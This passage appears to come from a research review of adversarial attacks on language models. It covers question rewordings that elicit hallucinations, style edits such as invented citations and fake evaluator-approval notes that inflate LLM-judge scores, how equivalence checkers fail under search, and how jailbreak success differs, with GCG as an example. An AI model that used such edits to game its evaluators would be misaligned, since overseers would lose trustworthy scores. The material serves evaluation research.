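*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* applies the same idea to questions about a passage. The model receives the passage and a question, and the attacker may reword only the question. An attack succeeds if the original answer was faithful to the passage, the new answer is not, and the two questions entail each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, judged both faithfulness and equivalence.

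An adapted version of SECA succeeded on 10% to 40% of the questions in one general collection, depending on which of five commercial models it attacked. On a collection whose passages deliberately contradict common knowledge, the range was 47% to 70%, and GPT-5-mini was the most vulnerable. With those passages, a model can answer from either the text or what it learned in training, so a slight rewording of the question may be enough to change its answer.

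The study also shows how much stricter a language model can be than a similarity threshold. For attacks that swapped single words, the search first checked the cosine similarity of sentence vectors, which takes little compute, and the language model then checked the results. With thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99, the language model rejected between 75% and 100% of the questions that had passed the first check and changed the answer. The test seems to have used only about a dozen questions per setting, but even a similarity of 0.99 clearly did little to ensure that the language model would accept a question.

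The language model made mistakes too. Two annotators checked 150 examples. One agreed with 81.5% of the model's approvals and the other with 89.3%. The model also rejected 12% of the pairs that one annotator considered equivalent and 19% of those that the other did. It was therefore less lenient than SECA's checker, although the two studies used different questions and annotators. Some of the errors may be matters of opinion, since the annotators often disagreed with each other.

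Some of the paper's example attacks are convincing. One changes "What was the original purpose of the Speicher Allgemeine?" to a question about the "initial intent" behind its creation. The passage describes a former granary, but the model replied that the intent was to transform the technology of building concrete silos.

Other rephrasings are harder to accept. One original question was who the competitors of Hercules Capital are, and the passage lists types of competitor, such as banks and venture capital funds, without naming any. The new version was which companies compete with Hercules and "belong to the same industry". The model replied that it couldn't answer from the passage, which is a fair reply to a request for particular companies. In another case, a question about the best description of a disease in Tasmanian devils was replaced with a different question, about the "specific,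 modern biological classification" of an organism that spreads by contact.

The checker's instructions may have contributed to this. The formal definition requires entailment in both directions, but the instructions allow new information if it is "important to the question" and doesn't contradict the original. SECA's checker allows no new information except what the answer options contain. So two papers can both claim "semantic equivalence" while applying different rules.

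### Does a change of style change the score an answer deserves?

Language models also score other models' answers, for example in public rankings. An attacker can try to raise an answer's score by changing its style. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) built an attack that learns which edits raise a particular judge model's scores, choosing from a set they describe as preserving meaning. On one collection of questions, the attack raised the average score from 6.35 to 8.55 out of 9.

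They had GPT-5 rate how well each type of edit preserved meaning, from −1 to 1:

| Edit | What it does | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | Recasts the answer as labelled fields | 1.000 |
| Verbosity | Adds redundant sentences | 1.000 |
| Emoji | Adds an emoji | 0.986 |
| Distraction | Adds something irrelevant | 0.950 |
| Bandwagon | Says that others approve of the answer | 0.940 |
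| Sentiment | Makes the tone cheerful | 0.887 |
| Authority | Adds an invented book citation | 0.717 |

For a judge, the correct label is the score an answer deserves, which can change even if the meaning doesn't. Adding redundant sentences keeps the meaning almost by definition, but it makes an answer worse if the reader wants a short one. Headings and lists might make a long answer clearer, and a judge would then be right to score it slightly higher.

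The authority edit changes both the meaning of the answer and the score it deserves. The invented source adds a false statement, and a competent judge who noticed it would lower the score. A judge that raises the score instead makes a worse error than responding to style, but it has not scored two equivalent answers differently. The bandwagon edit has a similar problem. The example given to the rewriting model adds a note that 80% of previous evaluators gave the answer 10 out of 10. GPT-5 rated this type of edit 0.940, presumably because the rest of the answer was intact, but the note is false evidence about the answer's quality, which is what the judge has to assess.

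Whether a change of tone matters depends on the task. A cheerful reply to a request for dinner ideas may be as good as a neutral one. Yang and colleagues illustrate the sentiment bias with a summary of trial results that calls the trial "a wonderful success". If the original summary only reported the results, the new wording is a stronger claim, and a judge should check whether the results support it.

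Most of the increase still appears to have come from style. When Yang and colleagues had another model strip stylistic elements from all the answers, the attacked answers scored 6.67 and the originals 6.29. If their content had been better, the attacked answers would probably have kept more of their 2.2-point lead. Stripping might also remove an invented citation, though, so the test doesn't separate harmless style from false claims. The attack also raised scores on factual questions, where presentation should matter least. But it allowed up to 25 attempts at each answer, so random variation in a judge's scores would have helped it.

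Yang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the original and final answers, which averaged more than 0.9. As the earlier examples of negated sentences showed, high similarity is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved. It also doesn't show whether both versions deserve the same score, because people would have to mark them to establish that.

### Why a search finds the checker's mistakes

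Morris calls a text a second-order adversarial example if the model that judges similarity wrongly accepts it, whatever the classifier under attack predicts. A first-order example is one that the similarity model correctly accepts and the classifier gets wrong. The example in which two men sitting down became two women standing was second-order.

Morris tested how easily a checker could be fooled by using a program that replaced at least three words of a text with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score above the threshold. Morris then compared the number of successful antonym swaps with the number of successful ordinary synonym attacks over a range of thresholds. The comparison gives a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the checker lets through many synonym attacks before it lets through many antonym swaps.

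A common sentence encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73 across nine classifiers, and BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using context-dependent vectors, scored between 0.29 and 0.59. But BERTScore had done better than the encoder at telling synonym swaps from antonym swaps in a fixed set of sentences, scoring 0.710 against 0.635, where guessing would score 0.5. Morris suspects that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and worse at larger ones. Accuracy on a fixed sample did not predict how well a checker would perform when an attack searched for its mistakes. The human checks of language models described above also used fixed samples. SECA's sample can't have consisted only of successful attacks, since the checker had rejected about 40% of the pairs.

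Morris found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones and concluded that most published adversarial examples may be first-order. However, Morris counted every success of the synonym attack as first-order without asking people whether the meaning had stayed the same.

A search can turn up the checker's mistakes even if nobody is trying to fool the checker. Suppose that a share c of the candidate rewordings change the question, and that the checker wrongly approves a share a of those but approves all the valid ones. Let t be the chance that a changed question appears to fool the model, and s the chance that a valid rewording does. The share of reported successes that are invalid is then

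c·a·t / (c·a·t + (1 − c)·s).

t is usually much larger than s, because a good model rarely changes its answer when the question is the same but should often change it when the question is different. Suppose that c is 10%, t is 50% and a is 25%, roughly what the first SECA annotator's judgements imply. If s is 5%, 22% of the reported successes are invalid. For a better model with an s of 1%, the invalid share rises to 58%, although the checker is no worse. Faulty test labels caused the same problem when researchers selected items because a model had failed on them.

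These numbers are illustrative, but some of the evidence fits them. For example, 40% of Rajeev and colleagues' apparent successes had changed the mathematics problem. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite messages so that a classifier would mislabel them. With Llama-3-70B as both attacker and checker, the simpler of their two methods succeeded more often on two sets of spam messages (74% against 64% on one of them). But when the researchers read the results, many of the simpler method's texts were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them. The checker had still given these texts high similarity scores. Sultana and colleagues recommend using GPT-4o as the checker instead, which reduces the problem only if GPT-4o makes fewer such mistakes under the same search.

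Other models' answers could provide a partial check on the label. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for edits to MMLU questions that make one model fail while two others still choose the recorded answer. The researchers wanted to show that someone could manipulate a ranking, and they acknowledge that replacing words "can subtly alter meaning". But if an edit had changed the correct answer, the other two models would probably have changed their answers too. This condition is the opposite of the first filter in *Adversarial GLUE*, which kept texts that fooled several models and so favoured those whose label had changed. But requiring two models to choose the recorded answer also discards valid questions that fool all three.

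The most direct remedy is for people to check the successful attacks after the search has finished. Researchers can then report the share that people accept, as Rajeev and colleagues did. People would also need to check the small model that Zhou and colleagues trained to score word swaps before it could guide a search.

### Prompts judged by what they produce

None of this applies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. Liang and colleagues, comparing jailbreaks with their own method, explain that jailbreaks are meant to get past the model's safety mechanisms, so a prompt that hides its purpose, tells a story or contains gibberish is as acceptable as any other.

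They illustrate this with the instruction "Respond falsely", placed before the question about 24 = 2p. If the model then gives a wrong answer, it has only done as it was told, and the test shows nothing about hallucination. In a jailbreak, doing as the user says is the failure. The developer has decided that the model should refuse certain requests however the user words them, so the correct response comes from the developer's rules and not from an earlier version of the prompt. If J is a judge that returns 1 when a response breaks those rules, the attack succeeds when

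J(f(x)) = 1,

and no original x₀ appears in the condition. An attacker may start from a plain request that the model refused, but need not keep its wording or its full meaning as long as the response contains what the attacker wanted.

The different goals also affect which methods work. Liang and colleagues compared SECA with GCG, a jailbreak method that adds strings of odd characters to a prompt. On the multiple-choice questions, GCG's success rates over 30 tries on three models were 0.6% to 9.9%, lower than those of the unmodified questions. The checker also judged at least 96% of GCG's prompts not to be equivalent to the originals, which would not matter for a jailbreak.

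Dropping the original text avoids the need to compare two texts, but somebody still has to decide whether a response breaks the rules. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this kind of change has made the problems researchers study with large language models less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Progress was slow even on the comparatively simple problem of small changes to images, and they think another decade of work may bring little real progress.

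A valid adversarial example is harder to define for jailbreaks than for images, where a program can measure the distance and compare two labels. A response to a jailbreak may be only partly forbidden, or look dangerous but be wrong, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it counts. Researchers often use a language model as J to judge large numbers of responses. A search that keeps whatever J accepts will also keep what J accepts by mistake, just as a search for rewordings keeps those that an equivalence checker wrongly accepts.
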